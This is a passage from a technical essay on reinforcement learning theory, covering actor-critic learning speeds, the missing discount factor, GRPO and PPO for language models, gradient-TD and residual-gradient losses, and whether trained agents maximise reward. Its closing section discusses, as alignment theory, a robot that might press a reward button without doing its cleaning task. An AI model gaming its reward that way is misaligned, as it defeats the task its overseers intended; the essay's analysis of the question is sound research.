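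In the five-state examples, the single compatible feature is 1 − ρ for going right and −ρ for going left, and its best weight is 2 for any ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the critic estimates 1.6 for going right and −0.4 for going left, while the true values are 2 and 0. The policy earns 0.4 on average, so these estimates match the advantages exactly, though they are poor estimates of the values. The estimate for going right is higher by 2, so the actor learns to go right in all three examples.

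Konda and Tsitsiklis reached the same idea independently in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They point out that an actor with few parameters needs only the projection of the action-value table onto the compatible features, not the whole table.

The calculation above assumes that the critic fits the total reward that follows each action. A TD(0) critic with the same feature would learn a weight of zero, because every target for an action in A is zero. The moves out of A give no reward, and the feature is zero in the states after A because they offer no choice.

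TD(λ) can fix this by mixing targets that cover different numbers of steps, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. It is the same as TD(0) when λ = 0 and uses all the actual rewards when λ = 1. When the estimates for later states are zero, as they are here, each further step multiplies a reward's weight by λ. In the worst-case example, the estimated values of the two actions then differ by 2λ(2λ − 1). The actor learns to go left if λ is between 0 and 1/2 and right if λ is above 1/2, but the difference reaches its correct value of 2 only at λ = 1.

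### Learning at two speeds

Sutton and colleagues prove that their learner converges to a policy where the gradient is zero, provided the critic finishes fitting its estimates before each policy change. Konda and Tsitsiklis let the actor and critic learn at the same time. Both step sizes shrink over time, and the actor's shrinks fast enough that its ratio to the critic's tends to zero. After k steps, for example, the critic's might be 1/k^0.6 and the actor's 1/k. The policy eventually changes so slowly that the critic can learn as if the policy were fixed, and the actor can learn as if the critic had finished learning.

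Their theorems concern a learner that minimises its average cost per step, with a critic that has at least the compatible features. If the critic uses TD(1), the true gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, with probability 1. If the actor's parameters also stay bounded, the gradient converges to zero. With λ below 1, the gradient is only guaranteed to keep returning to within some distance of zero, but choosing λ close enough to 1 makes that distance as small as we like. Konda and Tsitsiklis extend this analysis to continuous states and actions in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

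These results limit which policies the actor can settle on, but they don't guarantee that it finds the best one. A zero gradient is a much weaker condition than the Bellman optimality equation, which only the best values satisfy. Konda and Tsitsiklis expect the actor to converge to a local optimum in practice.

In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) reverse the usual speeds, so that the actor learns much faster than the critic. The actor becomes almost greedy before the critic's estimates have changed much, so the critic's target is close to the value of the best available action, as in Q-learning. They prove that, with lookup tables, this learner gets arbitrarily close to the optimal values if the designer lets the actor's parameters grow large enough. In their experiments, it was about as accurate as an ordinary actor-critic learner.

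With a lookup table, whether the actor or the critic learns faster makes little difference to where the learner ends up. When states share estimates, the relative speeds can determine which fixed point the learner reaches, although the fixed points themselves stay the same. In the five-state example with two fixed points, suppose ρ starts at 0.1 but the critic's first estimates favour going right. If the critic is faster, it soon corrects its estimates to fit the current policy, under which going left looks better, and the learner ends up going left. If the actor is faster, it switches to going right before the critic corrects those estimates, and the new data then confirm that choice.

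### One goal, two goals or a joint resting point

The critic corrects errors of prediction, and the actor changes behaviour. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an openly speculative essay on how learners turn feedback into better strategies, describes a system that maximises utility in one part and accuracy in another as "two different consequentialist agents". The concern is that such a system lacks a single aim. But a critic does not choose actions to make its predictions come true, so it is closer to a source of beliefs than a second agent.

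Game theory offers a more exact description. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats the actor and critic as the two players. In its simplest example, the actor chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of −a²/5, so the best choice is 0. The critic estimates the reward as wa, where w is its only parameter, and learns only from the actor's current choice.

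If the actor chooses a = 0.5, the reward is −0.05, and the critic fits it exactly with w = −0.1. An ordinary actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate, −0.1, which is half the reward's true slope of −0.2. It misses the other half because it treats w as fixed, although changing a would also change the best-fitting w. A leader that accounts for the critic's response follows the full slope of −0.2.

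When the actor and critic learn at similar speeds, the ordinary updates make them circle before they settle. As the actor passes 0 from above, the critic's parameter w is still negative, so the actor overshoots and turns back only after the critic has raised w above zero. Zheng and colleagues found that accounting for the critic's response removed this cycling.

*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) proves that the leader's gradient equals the true policy gradient if the critic is a lookup table and weights its errors by how often the policy visits each state and action. This holds even if the critic makes semi-gradient updates. Under these conditions, the learner has one goal, expected reward, and the critic's accuracy is a means to it.

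They also give an exact formula for what an ordinary actor leaves out. In an undiscounted episode, it says that

expected reward = critic's estimate at the start + expected sum of TD errors

In the worst-case example, the critic's estimate is 1 higher for going left than for going right. But the TD errors add up to 3 − 3ρ on the right-hand path and −3ρ on the left-hand path, so their sum is 3 higher for going right. Combining the two gives the true difference of 3 − 1 = 2 in favour of going right.

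Wen and colleagues use this formula to build a residual actor-critic learner, which trains a second critic on the first one's errors and adds the second critic's estimates to the actor's update. On three simulated control tasks, it learned from less experience than a standard learner. Wen and colleagues' version of the leader-follower update showed no clear benefit on these tasks, but Zheng and colleagues report that their own version always did at least as well as the standard algorithms and often much better. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks that both groups used in these tests.

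An ordinary actor-critic learner with shared estimates is best described by a joint fixed point, meaning a policy and a set of estimates that leave each other unchanged. In the worst-case learner, the actor and the critic each end up succeeding by their own standard, but the learner earns 0 when it could earn 2. We can work out where it ends up from the pair of equations, but not from "predict accurately" or "maximise reward" alone.

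### The missing discount factor

Maximising J requires the factor γᵗ in the actor's update, which gives less weight to decisions late in an episode. Most programs leave it out but keep a critic that discounts future rewards. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reports that none of the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library includes the factor. Only one of the papers that introduced these algorithms mentions the omission.

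Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, even if the critic's values are exact. Their proof uses the same test of mixed derivatives that TD(0) failed on the three-state ring. In their example, the first action in state 1 leads to state 2 and the second ends the episode. In state 2, the first action pays 1, the second pays nothing, and either one ends the episode. Each state has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, which sets the probability of the first action there, p₁ or p₂. The expected changes in the two parameters are

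θ₁: γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂

θ₂: p₁p₂(1 − p₂)

The two mixed derivatives differ by a factor of γ, so the update is not a gradient.

The omission does little harm in this example, because both probabilities still rise towards 1, which is the best policy. Dividing the step size for θ₁ by γ would even turn the update into the gradient of the undiscounted reward, p₁p₂. In their other example, however, a single parameter controls the policy in every state, and the learner approaches the worst possible policy. It makes two choices between actions a and b:

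| Choice | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then 100 | 2, then −100 |

The discount factor is 0, so J counts only the first reward. Let p be the probability of choosing a. The first choice adds 2p(1 − p) to the actor's expected update, making a more likely. The second subtracts 4p(1 − p), because the critic's estimates exclude the later rewards of 100 and −100. The factor γᵗ would remove the second contribution, but without it the total is −2p(1 − p), so the learner chooses b more and more often. Its first reward approaches −1 and its total reward approaches −99, both the lowest possible. Always choosing a would give 1 and 99.

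This learner's parameter has no fixed point. Its expected update is negative at every finite value, so it decreases forever while p approaches 0. If we describe the learner by p instead, p = 0 and p = 1 are both fixed points, and only p = 0 is stable. The same is true of the gradual actor in the worst-case five-state example. For actors like these, a defender of fixed-point ascription should state the fixed point in terms of the policy, not its parameters.

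*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats an update without the factor as a biased approximation to the gradient of undiscounted reward. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, consider a learner that is supposed to maximise discounted reward, and interpret the omission as an auxiliary task, which the learner trains on alongside its main task. We can split the weight of 1 on each decision into γᵗ, which the true gradient requires, and 1 − γᵗ, which is additional training on later decisions. In the example with two choices, all the training on the second choice is additional, and it outweighs the training on the first.

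A third interpretation follows from a formula that Nota and Thomas use in their proof. At any moment, the update is the gradient of a weighted sum of state values, where the weights are set by the current policy's state visits and held fixed. When the policy changes, the weights change too, and the learner starts to follow the gradient of a different sum, much as a TD learner's loss changes with each new frozen copy of its estimates.

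Nota and Thomas limit their result to learners that train on data from the current policy in episodic tasks. It doesn't cover learners that also replay old experience or get a bonus for varied behaviour. Programs without the factor often work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas say the reason is still an open question.

### Actors that climb the critic's output

Some actors don't use the policy gradient theorem in the form above. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor is a network μ that outputs a single action for each state, such as the force on a robot's joint. It changes its parameters to raise the critic's estimate of that action:

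θ ← θ + β ∇μ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a), with a = μ(s)

The last term is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. The reward doesn't appear in the actor's update and affects the actor only through the critic. The critic trains on stored experience by a TD update with a target network.

A critic can predict the reward for the chosen action exactly and still get the slope wrong. This would happen in Zheng and colleagues' one-step example if we changed the reward to 1 − (a − 0.5)², so that the best action is 0.5, with a reward of 1. The critic still estimates the reward as wa and fits w only to the current action. At a = 0.5, it predicts the reward exactly with w = 2, but a slope of 2 pushes the actor upwards, although the true slope there is zero. If the actor starts above 0 and moves slowly, it ends at the upper limit, a = 1, where the reward is 0.75. If it starts below 0, it settles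 at −0.5, where the reward is 0. The critic predicts the reward exactly at both of these actions. Training the critic on a range of nearby actions would help it learn the slope, provided it could represent a curve.

Soft actor-critic uses a stochastic policy and adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's actions are. If the actor can represent any policy, its best response to a fixed critic is a softmax policy with a temperature equal to the size of the bonus. In the worst-case five-state example, a bonus of size 1 would make ρ settle at about 0.27 instead of falling towards 0. The learner would have a finite fixed point and earn about 0.54 per episode, although the critic would still rank the two actions wrongly. A fixed-point ascription for soft actor-critic has to mention the bonus, because even with exact values the learner gives up some reward to vary its actions.

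The bonus can also make learning steadier. When Zheng and colleagues added one to their original example, the ordinary updates and the leader-follower updates behaved similarly.

### Training language models with and without a critic

Developers also use these methods to train language models. Each token is again an action, and the reward usually comes at the end of a response. It usually comes from a program that checks the answer or a model that predicts which responses people prefer. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a critic estimates the final reward from each partial response. PPO collects a batch of responses, then updates the language model to increase an objective computed from that batch. The objective limits the gain from changing any token's probability.

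Nota and Thomas point out that such an objective can have a true gradient while the batch and value estimates stay fixed, even if no single function covers all of training. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1 for language models, in which case γᵗ is always 1 and omitting it makes no difference.

The harm a poor critic can do depends on how PPO uses it. If PPO subtracts the critic's estimate from the actual final reward, errors in the estimate add noise but don't change the expected direction of the update. In the worst-case five-state example, subtracting the same number from the total rewards of 2 and 0 still leaves the reward for going right higher by 2. If the critic's estimate for a later point in the response replaces some of the actual reward, its errors can change the expected direction of the update, as they do in that example.

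Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 model, doesn't use a critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO has no value estimates and no Bellman equation to solve. VAPO, which ByteDance published in 2025, went back to using a critic.

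Without a critic, we can again describe the goal of training with an objective, but it may not be the expected reward. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a fraction p of the model's responses to a prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. If we ignore clipping and any penalty for moving away from the original model, subtracting the average alone gives gradient ascent on p. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes the objective to 2 arcsin √p, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

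This division can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a change would raise the success rate on one prompt from 50 to 53 per cent and lower it on another from 99 to 98 per cent. The average success rate would rise, but GRPO's objective would fall, because the first prompt would add about 0.06 to it and the second would subtract about 0.08. GRPO would therefore push the model towards the opposite change. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division, which avoids this effect.

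## Fixed points and losses compared as grounds for ascribing a goal

Some algorithms closely related to TD descend a loss. Comparing TD with them shows what a loss adds and whether a learner needs one to have a goal. Gradient-TD has the same fixed point as TD, and its loss is lowest there. The residual-gradient method often settles at a different point, even though the loss it descends, the squared TD error, looks like the natural one for TD.

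### Gradient-TD

Gradient-TD uses gradient descent to reduce the mean squared projected Bellman error. This error is the average squared distance the estimates move in a Bellman step followed by projection, so it is zero exactly at the projected fixed point.

The gradient of this error is a product of three averages, two of which involve the next state. A learner can't estimate both from the same transition, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Gradient-TD therefore learns a second set of parameters to predict the TD error from the features, which roughly doubles the computation.

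On the one-way, three-state ring, both TD and gradient-TD reach the correct values. With a step size of 0.1, gradient-TD takes about 2,080 steps to halve the mean error, ten times as long as TD, even if its second set of parameters is always up to date. Both learners pass all four tests for calling a fixed point a goal, but if we ascribe goals by losses, only gradient-TD has one.

Gradient-TD's loss is also built from TD's update. It is the squared size of the expected update, on a scale set by the features. Descending the loss drives the expected update toward zero, where the fixed-point equation is satisfied. The loss adds a measure of how far the learner is from satisfying that equation. Other measures would also work, such as the plain sum of the expected update's squared components, which has the same minimum and is what the first gradient-TD algorithm descended.

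The two learners behave differently off-policy. Take Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example again, with estimates of θ and 2θ, equal weights and a reward of 1 for leaving state 1. The average changes in θ per unit of step size are

TD: 0.5 + 0.16θ

gradient-TD: −0.064(0.5 + 0.16θ)

Both updates are zero at θ = −3.125, but TD moves away from that point and gradient-TD moves towards it. Only gradient-TD can have this fixed point as its goal, and we can tell this without the loss because TD fails the return test. With a single parameter, TD does descend a function, −0.5θ − 0.08θ², but it has no minimum. Ascribing a goal from this loss would give TD the strange goal of making θ as large as possible in magnitude.

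Gradient-TD can minimize its loss and still predict poorly. The true values here are 1 and 0, and the best fit is θ = 0.2, but gradient-TD converges to estimates of −3.125 and −6.25, where its loss is zero.

Gradient-TD as programmers run it does not descend a loss in all of its parameters either. Let v be the second parameter in the two-state example. In a standard version called GTD2, the average changes are

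θ: −0.16v

v: 0.5 + 0.16θ − 2.5v

The two mixed derivatives are −0.16 and 0.16, so this pair of updates fails the same test as TD on the ring. The updates descend a function in θ and climb the same function in v. *R-GTD* (2026) derives a regularised version of GTD2 from a saddle-point problem of this kind and proves that it converges to the saddle point. If v learns much faster than θ, then θ alone approximately descends the projected Bellman error. The two learning speeds do not affect the resting point, which is at θ = −3.125 and v = 0.

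According to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, including deep Q-networks, soft actor-critic and PPO, use semi-gradient TD. Asadi and colleagues observe that true-gradient alternatives have been less successful in applications. If having a goal required having a loss, then value learning in most deep reinforcement-learning systems would therefore have no goal.

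Researchers can sometimes prove that such learners converge without finding a loss for them. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, 2026) studies very wide two-layer networks trained with added noise. If the target stayed fixed, the network's parameters would settle into a particular distribution. Settai proves that the learner converges to a unique fixed point under a condition that makes the map from each target to that distribution a contraction. The noise and regularisation shift this point away from the ordinary Bellman solution, and the proof bounds the shift.

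### The residual-gradient method

The residual-gradient method, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1995, differentiates the target as well as the prediction. In its simplest form, it descends the average squared TD error. After each step it moves the earlier estimate towards the later one, as TD does, but it also moves the later estimate towards the earlier one.

In a textbook example of the effect, every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. The next move ends the episode, with a reward of 1 from B and 0 from C. The first move gives no reward, and there is no discounting. TD with a lookup table finds the true values of A, B and C, which are 1/2, 1 and 0.

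Let a, b and c be the estimates for A, B and C. Two squared errors contain b, (b − a)² on arriving in B and (1 − b)² on leaving it, and their sum is lowest when b is halfway between a and 1. Similarly, c should be halfway between a and 0, and a should be the average of b and c. The solution is a = 1/2, b = 3/4 and c = 1/4.

At these estimates every TD error is 1/4 in size, so the mean squared error is 1/16. At the true values, leaving B or C produces no error, but leaving A always produces an error of 1/2 because A has the same estimate whichever way the episode goes, so the mean squared error is 1/8. The residual-gradient method reduces its loss by moving the estimates for B and C closer together than their true values. A program that used these estimates to choose between entering C and taking a payment of 0.1 would enter C and receive nothing.

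If we said that TD's goal was to minimise the squared TD error, we would wrongly predict estimates of 3/4 and 1/4. That goal does correctly describe the residual-gradient method. Fixed-point ascription works for both learners, because setting the residual-gradient method's gradient to zero gives a fixed-point equation for it too.

We could try to repair the loss by averaging the TD error over the possible next states before squaring it. This gives the squared Bellman error, which is zero at the true values. To descend this error, a learner needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state, which a simulator can provide but ordinary experience can't.

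The repair also fails when states share estimates. Suppose A is really two states that look identical to the learner, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C, and each episode starts in one of them at random. The learner sees the same data as before. Each transition is now certain, so the Bellman error equals the TD error, and the loss is again lowest when B is valued at 3/4 and C at 1/4. The learner can't tell the two environments apart, but their losses have different minima, so no learner can find the minimum from this experience alone. In both environments, TD settles at 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

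### Small residuals and poor policies

In deterministic tasks, the residual-gradient method doesn't need a second sample. Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared it with TD on four such tasks in *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*. They trained neural networks on fixed sets of transitions, starting both methods from the same parameters each time. TD learned better policies in all four tasks.

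In one task, the learner crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. The residual-gradient method learned a bad policy in 38 of 80 runs, and TD never did. In one pair of runs, the residual-gradient method learned a bad policy with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, while TD learned a good one with a loss of about 10⁻⁵.

Each step gives a reward of −0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the Bellman equation holds between ordinary states if they all have a value of −0.2, because −0.01 + 0.95 × (−0.2) = −0.2. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the equation would fail next to the goal if the goal state's value were zero. Programmers usually fix the value at zero for a state that ends the episode, but Yin and colleagues did not, and the residual-gradient method lowered it to −1.26. Since 1 + 0.95 × (−1.26) is also about −0.2, the reward no longer made the states near the goal look better than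 the rest.

Yin and colleagues isolated the cause by training a network with only the part of the gradient that TD omits. This part changes the value of the state that follows a reward to cancel the reward, so the goal ended up with the lowest value of any state and the traps with the three highest. In a pole-balancing task, the full residual-gradient method again had a lower loss than TD, averaging 0.017 against 0.138, but in nine of ten runs it gave the states around a fall higher values than the return from balancing forever.

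These experiments are strong evidence against judging a value learner by its residual, but weaker evidence for ascribing goals by fixed points. If the goal's value is left free, the Bellman equation has many solutions, and both the good and bad networks nearly satisfied it. To predict which solution TD finds, we also need to know which estimates it changes. With a lookup table, TD would never change the goal's value, because no transition starts there, and this would determine which solution it finds.

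When Yin and colleagues continued training a bad network with TD, it left the bad solution and found a good policy, although its loss rose sharply at first. Their optimiser, Adam, may have contributed to this, because it rescales gradients and can take large steps even where they are almost zero. The tasks were also simple, and neither method used a target network. Yin and colleagues mention earlier work in which combining residual gradients with deep deterministic policy gradient improved performance in some environments, so differentiating the target isn't always harmful.

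### Stop-gradients and partial agency

A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning code to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a gradient. TD applies one to its target. Abram Demski's exploratory 2019 essay *Partial Agency* connects stop-gradients with optimisation that works through some of its effects and ignores others. If a choice affects an outcome in two ways and the optimiser accounts for only one, it doesn't generally reach the best outcome overall. We have to solve for a fixed point to find where it settles, as we do for an equilibrium in game theory.

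Forecasts that influence events provide a simple case. Suppose that publishing a forecast p of a bank run makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.6p, and that the forecaster uses a squared-error loss. With a stop-gradient on the chance, each update moves p towards the present chance, and p settles at 0.25, where the forecast is correct. The full gradient also includes the effect of p on the chance. A lower forecast makes runs rarer and the outcome easier to predict, so the updates lower p to 0. The expected loss is then 0.1, compared with 0.19 at p = 0.25, but the forecast is wrong because the chance of a run is still 0.1. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post from January 2023 that links to Demski's essay, states the general idea in its title.

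The residual-gradient method does something similar when it moves the estimates for B and C closer together, which makes the target for A easier to predict but reduces accuracy. TD's update doesn't reward making targets easier to predict, so it only fits predictions to targets. Demski describes learning what is true in the same way, as changing beliefs to match reality rather than changing reality to match beliefs.

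The essay's example is supervised learning, in which a program learns from correct answers. A network could give a slightly worse answer now that made later questions easier, but training would not specifically reinforce this. Demski contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which does take into account how actions help later. The comparison with TD therefore applies to TD's value estimates, not its choice of actions. A Q-learner will accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later, but its update doesn't reinforce an action for leading to states whose values are easy to predict.

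A stop-gradient excludes the update's effect on the target from the gradient but doesn't remove that effect, so TD can still diverge in the two-state example.

### Three ways to give TD a loss

A defender of loss-based ascription can reply that TD does have a loss if we look for the right kind. Asadi and colleagues write the loss as a function of two sets of parameters, w for the prediction and θ for the target:

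H(θ, w) = ½ Σ d(s) (E[r + γV(s′; θ)] − V(s; w))²

Here d(s) is the weight on state s. TD copies w into θ after every gradient step, deep Q-learning does so after many steps, and fitted value iteration does so only once w reaches the minimum. Asadi and colleagues prove that, for suitable step sizes, the learner converges if the slope of H in w changes more with w than with θ. The proof also covers other measures of error, for which the update is no longer a Bellman step followed by a projection.

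H describes the update well, but it doesn't give the learner a goal unless we also use the fixed point. Setting θ equal to w and minimising H gives the parameters with the smallest Bellman error, which can be the wrong answer for TD. The right answer, as with the frozen copies on the ring, is the fixed point, where the w that minimises H with θ held fixed is equal to θ.

A second way works for reversible processes, such as the two-way ring. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that TD's average step is then exact gradient descent, even with a neural network, provided that the learner visits states as often as its policy does. If the error is the estimate minus the true value, the loss is

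γ × roughness of the error + (1 − γ) × mean squared error

Roughness is half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next. In the two-way ring, an error of 1 in one state gives a loss of 0.33. An error of 1 in all three states gives a loss of only 0.1, because the error is the same in every state and so has no roughness.

The proof compares TD's step, which contains only the forward terms for each transition, with the true gradient, which also contains the backward terms. If every transition is as common as its reverse, the forward and backward terms are equal on average, so the forward terms alone give the gradient's direction.

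Reversible processes are the best case for loss-based ascription. If the learner can't represent the true values, the loss gives a definite sense in which it is trying to approximate them. But Ollivier calls reversibility quite restrictive and says that the results mainly suit navigation problems, where the agent picks a neighbouring state and can always go back. We also can't tell from the policy alone whether a process is reversible.

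A third approach, from Liu and Olshevsky, covers any process but only linear, on-policy TD. They use almost the same function as Ollivier, but measure the error from the learner's fixed point instead of from the true values. They call TD's average step a gradient splitting of this function. On the one-way ring, the matrix that multiplies the errors has entries of −0.3 and 0 on opposite sides of its diagonal. Averaging each such pair gives −0.15, the corresponding entry for the two-way ring, where TD does follow a gradient. The averaged matrix and the original one produce steps with the same component towards the fixed point, and the rest of TD's step is perpendicular to that direction.

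Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard, in *Gradient Flow Approximations in Temporal Difference Learning*, also separate TD's motion into a gradient part and a part due to irreversibility. They look for a change of coordinates that makes the second part much smaller when the process is nearly reversible. Such a change usually exists for linear TD, but not for the one-way ring, where the sideways motion rotates the errors within a plane in which the quadratic is equally steep in every direction. It generally doesn't exist for nonlinear estimates either. Some TD learners therefore come close to having a loss, but we can't say that all of them do.

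### Why a shrinking function need not be an objective

Gradient splitting explains why TD approaches its fixed point, but many functions decrease as it does so. On the one-way ring, small average TD steps reduce all three functions in this table. Each of the two rows is a different way for the estimates to be wrong.

| Errors in states 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of squared errors | Liu and Olshevsky's function | Squared size of the expected update |
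|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The second set of estimates is better by the first function but worse by the other two. An objective should determine which set is better, but TD reduces all three functions and follows the gradient of none. Calling one of them TD's objective would be as arbitrary as saying that a cooling cup of coffee minimises the square of its distance from room temperature rather than the cube. All three functions are zero at the same point, but they can give different rankings of estimates elsewhere.

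Even when a learner truly follows a gradient, we have some choice about which loss to say it descends. As Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard point out, whether a motion follows a gradient depends on how we measure distances between parameter settings. Suppose a Monte Carlo learner visits state 1 twice as often as the other states. We can say that it descends a squared error that gives state 1 double weight, or that it descends an unweighted squared error with a double step size for state 1. With a lookup table, both losses are lowest at the same estimates.

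Deep-learning programs report a critic loss, which is the average squared difference between targets and predictions in a batch. This loss can rise while the learner improves, because the targets move, even though people often say that the critic minimises it. In the example with A, B and C, if TD starts from the residual-gradient solution of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, the average critic loss doubles from 1/16 to 1/8 as the estimates move to the true values.

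"TD error" is also ambiguous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) distinguish two meanings: the gap between the target and the prediction, and the change an update makes to the prediction divided by the step size. The two are equal with a lookup table, but they differ in the two-state example, where the estimate for state 2 is 2θ. If the gap there is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the update changes θ by 0.2 and the estimate by 0.4, so the second quantity is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

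Rojas and Lee found that the two quantities called the TD error differed more in a network with 6.7 million parameters than in one with 0.4 million, when both learned the Atari game Breakout. They also tested an algorithm that uses the TD error to estimate its average reward per step. In Breakout, this estimate could diverge when it used the first quantity and was more stable when it used the second. The claim that a deep learner reduces its TD error is therefore ambiguous, and neither quantity is a fixed function that the learner descends.

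### What each method gets right

Loss-based ascription gives the right goal for the residual-gradient method. With it, we can predict and explain the distorted estimates for B and C, and measure how much worse any other estimates are. We can also use a loss to work out which way a learner will move from any starting point, so we don't need to check separately that it moves towards the minimum. But loss-based ascription gives no goal to TD on the one-way ring, even though TD reaches the same values as gradient-TD, and faster. If we use the squared TD error as TD's loss, we predict the wrong estimates.

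Fixed-point ascription gives TD and gradient-TD the same goal when both converge, and gives TD and the residual-gradient method different goals when they converge to different points. It is also more general than ascription by a loss, because setting a loss's gradient to zero gives a fixed-point equation, but many fixed-point equations don't come from a gradient. However, the equation alone doesn't show whether the learner moves toward the fixed point or away from it, so we have to check stability separately, as in the off-policy example. In the grid task, we also have to know which estimates the learner can change.

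If a learner has a loss, the loss is worth using because it ranks the estimates, which the fixed-point equation doesn't do. But the lack of a loss is not a good reason to deny that a learner has a goal. Neither a low loss nor a solved equation is evidence of good behaviour, since the networks that failed to reach the goal in the grid had residuals of almost zero.

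## Whether a fixed point shows that a trained agent maximises reward

Textbooks often describe a trained reinforcement learner as an agent that maximises its reward. For Q-learning with a lookup table, we can support this description with an argument that has three premises:

1. Q*, the table of optimal values, is the only table that Q-learning's expected update leaves unchanged.
2. From every state, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value in Q* gets the most expected discounted reward available.
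3. The learner reaches Q*.

If all three are true, the trained agent is a reward maximiser, because its choices yield the most reward. Much of the debate is about a further question, whether the agent would also prefer reward to the task that the reward was meant to encourage.

### What the premises establish

The first premise holds because the Bellman operator is a contraction. To prove the second, let V*(s) be the highest value in Q* for state s. Applying any policy's Bellman operator to V* can't raise an estimate, because V*(s) is already the value of the best action in s. Applying it again can't either, because the new targets depend on estimates that are the same or lower. Repeated applications converge to the policy's true values, so no policy's value exceeds V* in any state. The greedy policy's operator leaves V* unchanged, so that policy's values are exactly V*.

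Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved the third premise in 1992 for a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often in an environment that doesn't change. The step sizes for each entry must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so an estimate that starts at 0 with a constant target of 10 would never get past 5. Steps that don't shrink fail the second condition, and random variation in the rewards keeps the estimates moving around the correct values.

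The corresponding argument from a loss is weaker, because a low loss is only evidence about the situations that came up in training. Suppose a learner always starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going left gives nothing and leads to state C, where one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives nothing. A policy that goes right gets the most reward possible from A, whatever it would do in C. If someone later started it in C, it might choose the action that gives nothing. A learner at the fixed point, Q*, also has the correct value for each action in C.

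However, this extra strength comes from the exploration that the third premise requires, not from the idea of a fixed point. If a Monte Carlo learner with a lookup table tried everything, its loss would give some weight to C, and it would have to get C right too to minimise that loss. A reward maximiser has to choose well in unfamiliar situations, but the theorem guarantees good choices only because it assumes the agent has already explored every situation.

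### Which premises fail in practice

A robot cannot try a destructive action, such as driving off a roof, infinitely often. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this problem with the example of a drug that is extremely rewarding but available only on the other side of the world. Repeatedly applying the Bellman optimality operator spreads the drug's value back one step at a time, until the best action for someone at home is to set off and take it. People avoid this outcome by never trying the drug, and a real learner can also leave actions untried.

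Lookup tables are just as unrealistic for large problems. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, so no table could hold a value for each. When states share parameters, the first premise also fails, because the projected fixed point usually differs from Q*. The learner may not even reach the projected fixed point. If the environment responds to the policy, as in Newcomb's problem, a value learner may settle on a suboptimal policy.

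Even when every premise holds, the conclusion covers only the environment and rewards the learner trained on, because a frozen table doesn't respond to new rewards.

### Turner's objection

In 2022 Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A person like this would rather get the reward of eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so even a lookup table could qualify without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

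Turner's case rests on what reward does during training. In a policy gradient method, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it recognise and carry rubbish. The robot may later learn that someone delivers the reward by pressing a button. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since training has not strengthened any tendency to seek reward itself. If the robot can predict that pressing the button would make it care less about rubbish, its current aims give it a reason to avoid the button.

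Turner restricted this thesis to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, in which the agent doesn't use a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions. The convergence argument is about Q-learning, so the thesis doesn't directly contradict it. In a discussion with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, Turner added that "gradient descent finds policies with a lot of reward" describes basic policy gradient methods but not deep Q-networks. A deep Q-network's loss depends on its stored experience, which depends on its policy, which depends on its earlier updates.

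The objection about exploration does apply to Q-learning. Suppose a robot has one state and two actions. Cleaning gives a reward of 0.8, and pressing the reward button gives 1 without any cleaning. The discount factor is 0.9. If the robot has only ever cleaned, its estimates are 8 for cleaning and 0 for pressing, and a greedy robot will clean forever.

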